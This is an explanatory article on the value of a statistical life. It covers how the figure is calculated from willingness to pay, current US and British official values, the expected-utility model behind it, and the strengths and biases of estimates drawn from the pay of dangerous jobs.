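# The value of a statistical life and the pricing of small risks of death

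## What a statistical life is and how its value is calculated

Governments use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to weigh safety against money. Suppose 10,000 people each pay $1,000 for a measure that cuts each person's chance of dying in the coming year by 1 in 10,000. On average, the measure prevents one death (10,000 × 1/10,000). The group pays $10 million in total, so its VSL is $10 million.

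That one expected death, the sum of small risks across many people, is the "statistical life". If the group would otherwise expect ten deaths over the year, the measure lowers the expected number to nine, but the actual number could easily be six or fourteen by chance. Nobody, including the survivors, can tell who lived because of the measure and who lived by luck.

Dividing one person's payment by the change in that person's risk gives the same answer, since $1,000 divided by 0.0001 is $10 million. *Mortality Risk Valuation in Policy Assessment*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), gives the example of people who would pay $50 on average to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000, which makes their VSL $5 million. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, an explanatory page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), uses an average payment of $100 for the same reduction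 in risk, which makes the VSL $10 million.

The agency's example gives the same VSL as the opening one only because, in the round numbers used, people pay ten times as much for ten times the safety. Whether real people would pay in proportion is an empirical question. An analyst who applies a VSL from one size of risk to a very different size is assuming that they would.

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up for a stated reduction in risk. OECD economists define it formally as the largest sum that could be taken from someone's income or wealth in exchange for the improvement without leaving that person worse off. Willingness to accept is the least a person would take as compensation for a stated increase in risk, such as extra pay for a more hazardous job. The VSL is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their chance of dying, expressed per expected death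 (the next section derives the formula). Analysts usually treat willingness to pay and willingness to accept as about equal for small changes in risk, but the two differ greatly for large changes.

Estimates of the VSL come mainly from two kinds of study. Wage-risk studies compare pay in more and less dangerous jobs and infer the VSL from how much more workers earn for the added risk. Stated-preference studies survey members of the public about hypothetical payments or choices.

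### What the number does not mean

A VSL of $10 million reflects how people value small changes in their risk of death, although the name suggests a price on a human being. Nobody in the opening example paid $10 million, and hardly anyone in the group could have. EPA economists say that the VSL does not estimate what any person or group would pay to prevent the certain death of a particular individual, and they contrast it with a mugger's demand for "your money or your life". They apply it to changes in risk of at most about 1 in 1,000 per year. In 2003 the White House budget office similarly told federal agencies that terms like VSL "have no application to an identifiable individual or to very large reductions" in individual risk, in instructions that the economist James Broughel quotes in *Rethinking the Value of Life*.

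*The Value of Human Life* (Linnerooth 1979) explains that what people will pay for a little more safety depends on how much danger they are already in, so the rate they pay for small reductions in risk does not hold for large ones. Someone who pays $1,000 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death would not necessarily pay $1 million to remove a 1 in 10 risk. To escape certain death, they can pay no more than everything they own or can borrow. Perhaps no sum would compensate them for accepting immediate and certain death, yet they may take small risks for modest pay every working day. Linnerooth credits the economist Theodore Bergstrom with observing that these two attitudes are consistent. The VSL does not measure what a person would pay to avoid certain death or what they would require to accept it.

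The distinction between pricing risks and pricing lives matters because people's answers about small risks are limited evidence about large ones. What they would pay to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death is weak evidence of what they would pay to escape a risk of one in three. Broughel, a critic of the whole method, calls the distinction semantics. He is right that the arithmetic is the same either way. If an agency expects a rule to save two people, multiplying the VSL by two gives the same total as adding up what two million people would each pay to remove a one-in-a-million risk.

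Broughel's other complaint is harder to dismiss. People often pay far more to rescue a known individual, such as a child who has fallen down a well, than to save someone unknown, although a real person's life is at stake both times. He asks why the value of a life should depend on whether anyone knows whose it is. Linnerooth traces this puzzle to a 1969 article by Charles Fried, and reports that the decision theorist Howard Raiffa called the neglect of the unknown victims the "murdering of statistical lives". Official guidance mostly avoids the question by limiting where the number applies. *The Green Book* (2026), the British Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, explains that its safety values are population averages and rules them out for emergencies and rescues. This is a sensible rule for using the values, but it doesn't answer Broughel's question.

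Some economists would rather rename the VSL. In a 2010 white paper, EPA staff proposed "value of mortality risk reduction" and a smaller unit, dollars per "micro-risk", meaning a one-in-a-million chance of dying. A VSL of $10 million then becomes $10 per micro-risk, which sounds less like the price of a life. The agency stressed that the theory, the data and the total benefits of any policy would stay the same. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026), by a team led from the World Health Organization (WHO), lists other candidates, including "value of reduced mortality risk", the "micro-mort" for a one-in-a-million risk, and a "standardized mortality unit" for one in 10,000.

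A new label might not clear up the confusion. British officials already use a different one, the "value of a prevented fatality", and *The Green Book* still adds that it "is not the value of a life". The United States has kept the old term.

### From lost earnings to willingness to pay

Earlier analysts valued a life by what the person would have earned. Using the human capital method, they estimated the person's future earnings, discounted them to a present value, and counted that sum as the loss from the death. According to Linnerooth, the method began as a way to work out how much life insurance to buy. Economists later used it to measure the cost of accidents and disease, and by the 1960s and early 1970s analysts were using it to measure the benefits of life-saving programmes. The US highway safety agency was using it in 1972.

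The method is attractive because earnings are easy to look up, but it counts only the income society loses and ignores the person's own wish to go on living. Taken literally, it gives a retired person with no future earnings a value of zero. Pega and colleagues make the same criticism more mildly, noting that the approach covers lost production but omits the less tangible benefits of a longer life.

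According to Linnerooth, Thomas Schelling was the first to ask whether a person's earnings match what that person would pay for safety, in his 1968 essay *The Life You Save May Be Your Own*, and he saw "no reason to suppose" that the two had any particular relation. He judged a reduction in risk by what it is worth to the people who would receive it. In 1971 the economist E. J. Mishan tied this to the ordinary test for public projects, which is whether those who gain could in principle compensate those who lose and still come out ahead. Most safety programmes avert deaths only statistically, so the preference that counts in this test is each person's preference about a small probability of death. Willingness to pay measures that preference in the same units as the costs.

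The first estimates were low by present standards. In 1973 Richard Thaler and Sherwin Rosen used the pay of risky jobs to estimate the value at around $200,000. A survey that year about emergency coronary care produced estimates of $28,000 to $43,000 per expected life saved. Linnerooth found neither kind of evidence conclusive because workers may not know their risks and survey respondents struggle with probabilities, and both doubts persist.

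Government agencies took up the idea in the following decades. From the early 1980s onwards, presidential orders required or encouraged US agencies to compare the benefits and costs of their rules, so they needed a value for a statistical life. EPA's first economic guidance, issued in 1983, gave a range of $0.7 million to $12.9 million in 2001 dollars, so wide that the choice of value within it could determine whether almost any rule was justified. A year later, its analysts used a central figure of $4.6 million, drawn from six wage-risk studies, to assess limits on airborne particles. EPA's 1997 report to Congress on the Clean Air Act used 26 studies, comprising 21 wage studies and five surveys, and the agency's default value is still based on them.

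The Department of Transportation adopted a department-wide figure of $2.5 million in January 1993 (Gribbin, 2008, *Treatment of the Economic Value of a Statistical Life in Departmental Analyses*). In Britain, a minister told Parliament in July 1999 that preventing one road death was worth £902,500 in 1997 prices. The minister's answer, recorded in Hansard (1999), lists "human costs based on willingness to pay", lost production, medical costs and several smaller items.

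The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* (2026) describes a broad consensus on the VSL that held in US agencies for decades across administrations, and that the environmental agency unsettled by changing its practice in 2026. Some also dissent on principle, including Broughel, who would return to something close to the older method and value a life by the person's productive financial contribution over time. That would bring back the difficulty about retired people.

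### Current official figures

The table gives the main US and British values. The US health department (HHS) value comes from Kearsley (2026), *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*. The US transport value comes from the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updated in March 2026. The British workplace value comes from the workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*. The British road value comes from Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB (£) at 2022 prices*, whose figures are in 2023 prices despite the title.

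| Source | Value per expected death | Year |
|---|---|---|
| HHS (Kearsley) | $14.1 million (low $6.6 million, high $21.5 million) | for risks in 2026, in 2025 dollars |
| U.S. Department of Transportation | $14.2 million | base year 2025 |
| EPA | $7.4 million, which analysts update to the year of the analysis | 2006 dollars |
| HSE, workplace deaths | £2,264,000 | 2025 prices |
| Transport Scotland, road deaths in Great Britain | £2,411,659 | 2023 prices |

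The health and transport figures are close now because they were close more than a decade ago and have since been raised in much the same way, so their agreement means less than it would between two independent findings. Kearsley takes the midpoint, $9.0 million, of a literature review's range of $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars, and raises it by about 55 percent for inflation and growth in real earnings. The U.S. Department of Transportation does much the same from a figure of $9.1 million for 2012. These increases follow prices and pay and contain no new evidence about how people regard risk. The health department's own range, with a top more than three times its bottom, is probably the better guide to how precisely the value is known.

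The environmental figure looks much lower mainly because it is in 2006 dollars. Consumer price inflation alone would bring it to roughly $12 million today.

At recent exchange rates, both British values are less than a quarter of the American ones. Americans are richer than Britons on average, but by much less than a factor of four, so much of the difference must come from how each government calculated its value. The British value is based on a single 1999 study by Trevor Carthy and colleagues. *Annexe 5* (2020), part of a research report for the British government, noted that the study was over 20 years old and that replacing it would be difficult.

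The British totals also include more than willingness to pay. Of the HSE figure, £1,694,000 is "human cost" and the other £570,000 covers costs such as lost output, healthcare and administration. In Transport Scotland's breakdown for fatal road collisions, lost output makes up about a third of the casualty-related cost. The British figures therefore still partly use the lost-earnings method, and the gap with the United States would be even wider without that part.

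The US health department's value for 2024 was $13,429,139, which Pega and colleagues use as the starting point for their estimates for other countries. Many papers round the VSL to $10 million, which simplifies the arithmetic and is well inside the official range. But $10 million is about a quarter below the 2024 figure, so any benefit calculated from it will be lower by the same proportion.

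## The individual trade-off between money and survival

Economists derive the VSL from a model of one person who may or may not survive the coming year. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, sets out the standard version, which dates back to work by the economist Jacques Drèze in 1962. The person has wealth w and survives the year with probability s. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for that person. Write ua(w) for the utility of having wealth w and living, and ud(w) for the utility of having wealth w and dying. The utility of dying need not be zero, because people may care about what they leave to their heirs. Weighting each utility by its probability gives expected utility:

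U = s·ua(w) + (1 − s)·ud(w)

The model assumes that people choose whatever makes U largest. It also assumes that living is better than dying at any level of wealth, that an extra dollar is worth more to someone alive than as a bequest, and that extra dollars never become more valuable as a person gets richer. The utility of living covers everything that surviving the year makes possible, including later health, earnings and years of life.

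### Deriving the formula

Suppose the chance of survival rises by a tiny amount ds while wealth changes by dw. The better odds move a sliver of probability from dying to living, which raises expected utility by (ua − ud)·ds. The change in wealth affects the person in both outcomes, so it contributes [s·ua′ + (1 − s)·ud′]·dw. The prime marks marginal utility, the utility of one extra dollar. The most the person would pay is the sum that leaves expected utility where it started, so the two effects must cancel:

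(ua − ud)·ds + [s·ua′ + (1 − s)·ud′]·dw = 0

Rearranging gives the wealth surrendered per unit of survival chance:

VSL = −dw/ds = (ua − ud) / (s·ua′ + (1 − s)·ud′)

The numerator is the difference in utility between surviving the year and dying in it. The denominator is the expected utility lost by spending a dollar, allowing for the chance that the person dies during the year. Dividing the first by the second cancels the units of utility and gives an amount in dollars, so nobody has to measure well-being on an absolute scale.

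*Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1996) applies the formula to an imaginary person with wealth of 50 units and a 25 percent chance of dying, where ua = 10 + 5 ln(w), ud = ln(w), and ln is the natural logarithm. The numerator is about 25.6 and the denominator is 0.08, so the VSL is about 321, more than six times the person's wealth. The VSL can exceed wealth because it is a rate for small changes in risk.

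### Wealth and income elasticity

The VSL rises with wealth for two reasons. An extra dollar adds more utility if a person lives to use it than if they leave it as a bequest, so the difference in utility between living and dying grows as the person gets richer. A richer person also loses less utility, or at least no more, from each dollar spent on reducing risk.

Economists measure how strongly VSL depends on income with the income elasticity of VSL, the percentage by which VSL rises when income rises by one percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, a person whose income is 10 percent higher has a VSL about 5 percent higher. If it is one, VSL rises in proportion to income.

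The model is about wealth, but researchers can seldom observe wealth and mostly use income instead. Hammitt thinks this makes only a modest difference for most people, since the median American household in 2016 had an income of about $60,000 and wealth of about $95,000, or $30,000 without the value of its home. The distinction matters more when comparing one-time dangers with permanent ones, because people can draw on savings to escape a one-time danger but must use income to escape a permanent one.

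The theory fits estimates of the wealth effect poorly. In a common version of the model, the wealth elasticity must be larger than the person's relative risk aversion, a measure of how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as wealth grows. Hammitt reports that estimates of relative risk aversion start at around one and often exceed five, whereas most estimates of the income elasticity are one or lower. The conflict disappears in a model where people can also choose how many hours to work. The simple model therefore predicts the direction of the wealth effect better than its size.

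### The dead-anyway effect

The VSL also rises with the baseline risk of death. Money is worth less to someone who will probably die, so spending it reduces their expected utility by less. Pratt and Zeckhauser call this the "dead-anyway" effect. If bequests are worth nothing to the person, the denominator is s·ua′ and the VSL is inversely proportional to the chance of survival. Hammitt calculates that someone with a VSL of $10 million at a 99 percent chance of survival would have a VSL of at most $19.8 million at a 50 percent chance. For everyday risks the effect is very small. Doubling an annual risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 raises the VSL by about 0.1 percent.

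Zeckhauser and Viscusi (1990), in *Risk Within Reason*, illustrate the effect with a forced game of Russian roulette. The player can pay to remove one bullet from a six-chamber gun, which holds three bullets in one version and only one in the other. The player has no spouse or children, so money is worthless after death. Removing a bullet lowers the probability of death by 1/6 in both versions, but many people feel that removing the only bullet must be worth more.

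The algebra gives the opposite answer. Set the utility of death to zero. The highest price Z that the player would pay satisfies

p·u(Y) = (p + q)·u(Y − Z)

where p is the initial chance of survival, q is the improvement and Y is income. With one bullet, survival goes from 5/6 to certainty, so the player would pay until utility if alive fell to 5/6 of its original level. With three bullets, survival goes from 1/2 to 2/3, and the player would pay until utility fell to 3/4 of its original level. That is a bigger sacrifice, so the player should pay more to remove one bullet of three.

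A chain of cases gives a similar result without the algebra. The Big Questions' *Another Rationality Test* (2011), a blog post, starts with a player who faces a one-in-three chance of death and can buy complete safety. Two bullets in a six-shooter and one bullet in a three-shooter both fit that description, so the player should pay the same to empty either gun. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the player is executed at once or has to play with the three-shooter. The player should still pay the same to remove the bullet, because the money only matters if the player escapes execution. But the overall chance of death in this game is 2/3 without the purchase and 1/2 with it, the same as before and after removing one of four bullets from a six-shooter. Removing one of four bullets is therefore worth as much as removing both bullets when there are only two.

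Zeckhauser and Viscusi report, however, that people in experiments typically offer more to remove a single bullet when it is the only one, because that guarantees survival. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained this in 1979 by proposing that people replace probabilities with "decision weights" that do not rise in a straight line with them.

The dead-anyway effect gives a rational reason for part of the gap between spending on treatment and spending on prevention. Pratt and Zeckhauser point out that someone with a fatal disease might sensibly spend nearly everything on a small chance of a cure, because the money will probably be useless to them. The effect doesn't explain why strangers pay to rescue a child from a well, since the donors' own survival is not at stake. Governments spend money taken from people who mostly expect to live, so Pratt and Zeckhauser don't want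 them to copy the dying patient's willingness to pay. They would remove the effect from public valuations by asking what people would choose before knowing their own risks.

A "high-payment" effect works in the other direction. Someone who buys a lot of safety becomes poorer with every payment, so each further dollar is harder to give up. Pratt and Zeckhauser suggest that a community near a toxic waste dump might pay $1 million to prevent a tenth of an expected death, but that one resident bearing the whole one-in-ten risk would be unlikely to pay that much. They then took a population in which one person would die on average and varied how many people shared the danger. When fewer people shared it, the population's total payment was larger for a measure that removed a tenth of the risk but smaller for one that removed a quarter.

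The dead-anyway effect also depends on an assumption about insurance. In *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, Breyer and Felder (2005) consider a person who cares about their heirs, has few savings and cannot buy life insurance. Death would end this person's earnings, so a dollar may be worth more to the family after the death than before it. A higher risk of death then makes money more valuable and lowers the VSL. For people who don't want to leave a bequest, Breyer and Felder find that the VSL still rises with risk, even when insurance is perfect. The evidence doesn't settle which case is typical. In one survey they cite, people mostly offered to pay more for a risk reduction when their baseline risk was smaller, contrary to the dead-anyway effect.

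*Mortality Risk, Insurance, and the Value of Life* (Bauer, Lakdawalla and Reif, 2018, revised June 2026) drops the usual assumption that people turn all their wealth into annuities, which pay an income for life.

### Why payments for tiny risks should be nearly proportional

An indifference curve plots every combination of wealth and survival chance that a person finds equally good, and its steepness at any point is the VSL at that point. A person who buys safety moves along the curve, becoming poorer and safer. In the standard model both changes lower the VSL, so the curve flattens as the person buys more safety, which makes it convex.

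The most a person would pay for a risk reduction is therefore less than the reduction times the starting VSL and more than the reduction times the final VSL. In Pratt and Zeckhauser's example, cutting the risk of death from 25 percent to 18.75 percent would cost 20.0 units at the starting VSL and 12.2 at the final VSL. The person would pay at most 15.7.

For tiny risks the two limits are almost equal. Hammitt's illustrative person has wealth of $60,000, a 99 percent chance of survival and a VSL of $10 million. At that VSL, reducing the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is worth $100, or one six-hundredth of the person's wealth. If the wealth elasticity is one, paying $100 lowers the VSL by about 0.17 percent, and the gain in safety lowers it by no more than a thousandth of one percent. The most the person would pay is therefore between $99.83 and $100.

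If the reduction is ten times larger, at 1 in 10,000, strict proportionality would give a payment of $1,000, and Hammitt calculates $992. Even with an elasticity of three, at the high end of existing estimates, the payment is $976.

In theory, value can be treated as proportional to risk for small changes because any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. An analyst can therefore multiply the VSL by a small change in risk with almost no error. The approximation is good when the payment is a small part of the person's wealth. For a reduction of 1 in 1,000, paying at the starting rate would already take a sixth of this person's wealth, and the approximation becomes less accurate. Hammitt derives a formula for such larger risks.

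Researchers can use the same reasoning to test surveys. Herrera-Araujo, Rheinberger and Hammitt (2022), in *Valuing non-marginal changes in mortality and morbidity risk*, note that stated payments for very small risk reductions should be almost proportional to the reductions, and that many surveys fail this test.

Willingness to pay and willingness to accept should be about equal for small changes in risk, since a smooth curve has the same slope in both directions at its starting point. In *Valuing life over the life cycle*, St-Amour (2024) finds that the two are equal for one-off changes in a model of lifetime choices, but that people require more compensation than they would pay when the change is permanent.

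### The gunpoint value

The gunpoint value is the most a person would pay to avoid certain, immediate death, the opposite extreme from a tiny risk. In *Valuing Life as an Asset, as a Statistic and at Gunpoint*, Hugonnier, Pelgrin and St-Amour (2022) estimate it at $251,000, compared with a VSL of $4.98 million. They estimate the human capital value, an older measure based on earnings, at $300,000.

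All three figures come from one model, fitted to data on American households' spending, investments, health costs and insurance. The roughly twentyfold gap between the VSL and the gunpoint value therefore comes from the shape of the willingness-to-pay curve, not from differences in people or methods. The curve rises steeply for the first small risks and then flattens towards a ceiling, which is the gunpoint value. The VSL is the curve's initial slope extended in a straight line to a 100% risk of death. On these estimates, someone who kept paying at the VSL rate would spend the entire gunpoint value on removing the first five percentage points of risk.

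The dollar amounts are less certain than the ratio between them. In a 2018 working paper, Hugonnier and colleagues had put the VSL at $8.35 million and the gunpoint value at $447,000. Their revised estimates were both about two-fifths lower, but the ratio rose only from about 19 to about 20. The ratio was unlikely to change much because, in their model, it depends on the share of an extra dollar of wealth that people spend rather than save. That share was about 5 percent in the working paper, which gives a ratio of about 19.

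The gunpoint value is close to the human capital value because both measure a person's present and future resources. The threatened death is certain and immediate, so the person's attitudes to risk and delay do not affect the gunpoint value. The model also leaves out any wish to provide for heirs. A parent might keep some money for the children, which would lower the gunpoint value.

According to Hugonnier and colleagues' *Online Appendix* (2021), the economist Michael Jones-Lee showed in 1974 that a finite sum can compensate a person for accepting certain death if that person values bequests highly enough. Otherwise, no amount of money would be sufficient.

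Hugonnier and colleagues recommend the VSL for policies that slightly change the risks of many people, and the gunpoint or human capital value for lawsuits over a death and decisions about terminal care. They do not conclude that the VSL is too high.

### Premises a critic may deny

The roulette experiments are good grounds for rejecting expected utility. Zeckhauser and Viscusi accept that people often break the theory's rules, but believe that most would endorse those rules after reflection. That is a reasonable defence of the theory as a guide to good decisions, but a weaker defence of the VSL, because researchers estimate the VSL from what people do and say without much reflection. If people pay extra for certainty, they value removing a small risk completely more than an equal cut in a larger one, and a single VSL cannot describe both. However, a VSL can be derived without expected utility.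 St-Amour's 2024 model uses a different theory of choice and still produces a VSL close to $6.0 million.

Another premise is that people have stable preferences that surveys or wages can reveal. Herrera-Araujo and colleagues mention the view that people have not formed preferences about some of the goods valued in surveys. Preferences can also depend on the starting point. Zeckhauser and Viscusi report that, by the standards of expected utility, people overvalue preventing increases in a risk above its current level. The indifference curve then has a kink at the person's current position, so willingness to accept can exceed willingness to pay even for a very small change.

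The model also assumes that people know their risks. Zeckhauser and Viscusi describe how hard it is to tell a risk of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 100,000, and how people overestimate rare dangers such as tornadoes while underestimating heart disease and stroke. These mistakes distort VSL estimates. Suppose a worker accepts an extra $1,000 a year for a job that seems to add a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, which implies a VSL of $10 million. If the job actually adds a risk of 2 in 10,000, an analyst using accident records will calculate a VSL of $5 million.

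## Estimates from the pay of dangerous jobs

A wage-risk study pools the pay of thousands of workers like that one and estimates how much more they earn, on average, for each small increase in danger. Comparing safe jobs with dangerous ones gives the wrong answer, and often makes danger appear to lower pay. *The Value of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Aldy 2003) explains that people buy more safety as they get richer, so the most attractive jobs tend to be the best paid. For example, a surgeon earns more than a roofer and is less likely to die at work. The economist therefore has to compare workers who are alike except for the danger they face.

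Making a job safer costs the employer money, so for the same profit an employer can pay more for dangerous work than for safe work. Workers choose among the combinations of pay and danger on offer. Someone who picks a job has turned down a slightly safer job that paid slightly less and a slightly riskier one that paid slightly more. The slope of pay against risk at that point is therefore the rate at which the worker will trade money for a small change in the risk of death, which is the VSL.

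### From death records to a dollar value

Since 1992 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics has counted deaths at work in its Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, using death certificates, workers' compensation records and reports from government agencies. Economists turn the counts into death rates for each kind of job. In *Employer Monopsony Power Does Not Reduce the Value of a Statistical Life*, Cramer, Kniesner and Viscusi (2025) grouped jobs by combining 103 industries with 10 broad occupations. They averaged the deaths in each group over three years because many groups would otherwise have had none, and matched the rates to 1.3 million survey responses from full-time employees between 2011 and 2021.

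The usual wage regression is

ln(wage) = a + b·risk + c·X + error

where X stands for everything else the economist can measure. Cramer and colleagues' list includes education, experience, sex, race, marital status, union membership, state, broad occupation and the rate of nonfatal injuries. The coefficient b is the proportional rise in pay that goes with one more annual death per 100,000 workers, among people who match on the rest. Some economists use the plain wage instead of its logarithm. Theory doesn't favour either, and Viscusi and Aldy report that a more flexible form gave nearly the same VSL as the logarithm.

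Cramer and colleagues' simplest regression gives b = 0.00229. The average wage in their data is $29.35 an hour, or $58,700 for a year of 2,000 hours. One more death per 100,000 workers therefore goes with 0.229 percent more pay, which is about $134 a year. If 100,000 workers each bear that extra risk, they earn $13.4 million more between them, and on average one of them dies. In one line:

VSL = b × hourly wage × 2,000 × 100,000 ≈ $13.4 million

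The 95 percent confidence interval runs from $9.1 million to $17.8 million.

The premium is very small compared with the other influences on pay. At the national average of 3.5 deaths per 100,000 workers, this coefficient implies a premium of about $470 a year, less than 1 percent of the average wage. The standard deviation of pay in the sample is about $35,000 a year, and the controls account for less than half of the variation in the logarithm of pay. A modest correlation between danger and an unmeasured factor that affects pay could easily double the estimate or reduce it to zero.

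### The size of the risks

In the early 1990s the census recorded 1.5 deaths a year per 100,000 workers in finance, 3.8 in manufacturing, 13.4 in construction and 26.3 in mining. Most of the evidence therefore concerns annual risks between about 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, and even miners faced a risk of only about 1 in 4,000.

The regression line also connects the choices of different workers. Viscusi and Aldy imagine two workers, one in a safe job and one in a dangerous job, with the second less bothered by danger. The line passes through both of their jobs, but the first worker would want more than the second one's wage to take the dangerous job, because he minds the danger more. An analyst who uses the line to estimate the pay an ordinary worker would need to accept a large increase in risk will therefore understate it. Some later uses of the VSL involve risks hundreds or thousands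 of times larger than any in these data.

### Results from six decades of pay data

Viscusi and Aldy reviewed more than 60 studies from ten countries. The median estimate for the United States was about $7 million in 2000 dollars (roughly $13 million in 2025 dollars), and half of the American studies gave values between $5 million and $12 million. Estimates from other countries were of the same order of magnitude but somewhat lower, as one would expect given their lower incomes.

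Most of the American estimates below $5 million used death rates that insurance actuaries had compiled for 37 occupations. The average risk in those occupations was about 1 in 1,000 a year, so workers in them were probably unusually tolerant of danger. The actuaries had also counted deaths from every cause, on and off the job, so acting ranked among the riskiest occupations. Thaler and Rosen's pioneering estimate, about $1.0 million in 2000 dollars, used these death rates.

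Average estimates have since fallen. In the OECD's *Sources and characteristics of meta-data on VSL*, estimates from wage studies published before 2009 average $12.9 million in 2022 dollars, while estimates from actual behaviour published since then average $6.5 million. The two groups aren't quite comparable, because the newer one covers more poor countries and includes some studies of consumers. A companion chapter, the OECD's *Meta-analysis method and preliminary unadjusted VSL estimates*, puts the average for wage studies at $8.4 million, using a model that gives less weight to imprecise estimates.

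Analysts must now choose among many reviews as well as among individual studies. Averages in the main American reviews range from $4.3 million to $13.8 million after adjustment for income growth. To combine the reviews, Banzhaf (2022), in *The Value of Statistical Life*, assigned each one a weight and drew repeatedly from their combined distribution. The mean was $8.0 million in 2019 dollars, with a 90 percent interval from $2.4 million to $14.0 million. A second set of weights raised the mean to $8.9 million.

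That interval is wide mostly because economists disagree about method, so collecting more data of the same kind may not narrow it much. Bellavance, Dionne and Lebeau (2009), in *The value of a statistical life*, pooled 37 wage studies from nine countries and also traced much of the spread to differences in method. Payson, Dwyer and Payson, in *The True Value of, the Value of a Statistical Life (VSL)*, complain that the people who produce, apply, defend and object to VSL estimates barely talk to each other, so basic assumptions have gone unexamined.

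### Publication bias

A small study gives a noisy estimate, which by chance may be far too high or far too low, even negative. If researchers and journals publish the high estimates but not the low ones, the published estimates from noisy studies will be higher on average than those from precise studies. Analysts test for this by regressing the published estimates on their standard errors, then estimating the VSL that a perfectly precise study would give.

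In 2012 Doucouliagos, Stanley and Giles corrected for publication bias using the best estimate from each of 39 studies and arrived at $1.1 million, a cut of 70 to 80 percent. Viscusi (2018), in *Best Estimate Selection Bias in the Value of a Statistical Life*, extended the data to 68 studies. With one best estimate per study, the correction lowered the average from $12.2 million to $3.5 million in 2015 dollars, but with all 1,025 reported estimates it lowered the average only from $12.0 million to $8.1 million. He concludes that most of the apparent bias comes from selecting one best estimate per study, and that agencies can continue to rely on the literature.

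That conclusion depends on the full set being the fairer sample, which is debatable. The extra estimates went through the same authors, referees and editors as the headline ones, and a study that prints fifty variants counts fifty times. An author may also have good statistical reasons for preferring one result. Banzhaf takes four American values from Viscusi's article, ranging from $3.9 million to $12.3 million in 2019 dollars, depending on which set of estimates he uses and whether he adjusts for best practice.

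The test can also indicate bias when nobody has suppressed any results, unless the analyst controls for income. The VSL and its standard error are both multiples of the average wage, so both tend to be larger in studies of better-paid workers. The OECD, which makes no correction, notes that the test assumes the two are independent and can't identify the cause of any bias it detects.

Some kind of selection is hard to deny, though. The reviewers in one of the reviews that Banzhaf pooled had excluded negative estimates on the grounds that nobody's true VSL is negative. But chance error can push estimates too high as well as below zero, and they had kept the ones that were too high. Putting the negative estimates back lowered their central value by 24 percent. The uncorrected average of about $12 million is probably too high, but it is unsettled whether by a third or by two-thirds.

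### Unmeasured differences between jobs and between workers

Dangerous jobs are often also noisy, hot and exhausting. If employers pay extra for those things and the regression omits them, the extra pay will be attributed to the risk of death and the VSL will be too high. Viscusi and Aldy cite two studies in which omitting nonfatal injuries had this effect. But death and injury rates are so closely correlated that regressions with both often can't separate their effects on pay.

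Differences in workers' ability can bias the estimates in either direction. Capable workers can command good pay and give up some of it for a safer job, which hides the premium for danger. Hwang, Reed and Hubbard calculated in 1992 that this could bias estimates by about 50 percent, or even make danger appear to lower pay. John Garen was concerned about traits such as "coolheadedness" that are valuable only in dangerous work, and his correction roughly doubled the premium. Shogren and Stamland argued in 2002 that the bias runs the other way, because people who are good at avoiding accidents take the risky jobs while clumsier people take the safer ones. In their simulations, ignoring this difference in skill led to overestimates of the premium by up to a factor of four.

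Some industries pay well for reasons unconnected with danger, and critics including Dorman and Hagstrom argued in the 1990s that the apparent risk premium was really an industry premium. Viscusi and Aldy reply that many studies still find a risk premium after controlling for industry. In one study, the coefficient on risk was nearly the same with and without industry controls (0.0023 in one case and 0.0022 in the other). They add that when death rates are industry averages, controlling for every industry leaves no variation in risk to study. Death rates broken down by both industry and occupation ease this problem because they distinguish, for example, a construction firm's roofers from its accountants.

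Workers also choose jobs partly by their attitude to risk. Smokers, for example, work in more dangerous industries than nonsmokers but earn less extra pay for the danger, according to a 2001 study by Viscusi and Joni Hersch. They attribute the smaller premium to smokers' higher accident rates, which make them more expensive to employ in risky work.

One way to deal with hidden traits is to compare people who share them. *Birds of a Feather* compares spouses, because people tend to marry others like themselves. It relates the difference in spouses' wages to the difference in their job risks, which removes the effect of any attitude to danger or skill at avoiding accidents that they share. The estimated VSL is $9 million to $13 million in 2016 dollars. Traits that spouses don't share can still bias the estimate.

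Another way to estimate the VSL is to follow the same workers over time. Cramer and colleagues did this with a long-running survey of Americans, regressing each worker's change in pay on the change in the death rate of their job, which removes the effect of any fixed trait of the worker. They estimated a VSL of $20.1 million, but with only 4,572 observations the 95 percent interval ran from minus $1.7 million to $41.8 million. The method also magnifies the effect of clerical errors, because a job miscoded in one round of the survey looks like a change in risk. In addition, people change jobs for reasons that may also affect their pay.

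A change in workplace safety that came from outside would be better evidence. Jonathan Lee and Laura Taylor used randomized safety inspections as such a change. Their study is one of the nine behind the US health department's range, so at least part of that range is based on something closer to an experiment.

### Beliefs about danger

The regression uses recorded death rates, so it gives the wrong VSL if workers misjudge the danger of their jobs. Very few studies have measured workers' beliefs about this danger, and Viscusi and Aldy knew of none that had measured employers' beliefs.

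The limited evidence on whether workers know their risks is mildly reassuring. In a 1978 study, Viscusi compared the pay of workers who called their jobs dangerous with the pay of those who did not, and found about the same premium as when he used official injury rates. This suggests that workers can tell dangerous jobs from safe ones, but it doesn't show that they can tell a risk of 4 deaths per 100,000 from a risk of 8, and VSL estimates depend on differences of that kind.

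### Employers' power over wages

Cramer and colleagues found a higher VSL in markets where a few employers do most of the hiring, even though such employers can hold wages down and might be expected to underpay for danger as well. They measured this concentration by how far a few firms dominated the online job advertisements for each occupation in each local area. Wages were lower in the more concentrated markets, but the premium for danger was larger by enough to outweigh the lower wages. The VSL was $5.6 million at the 30th percentile of concentration, $12.9 million at the median and $19.0 million at the 70th.

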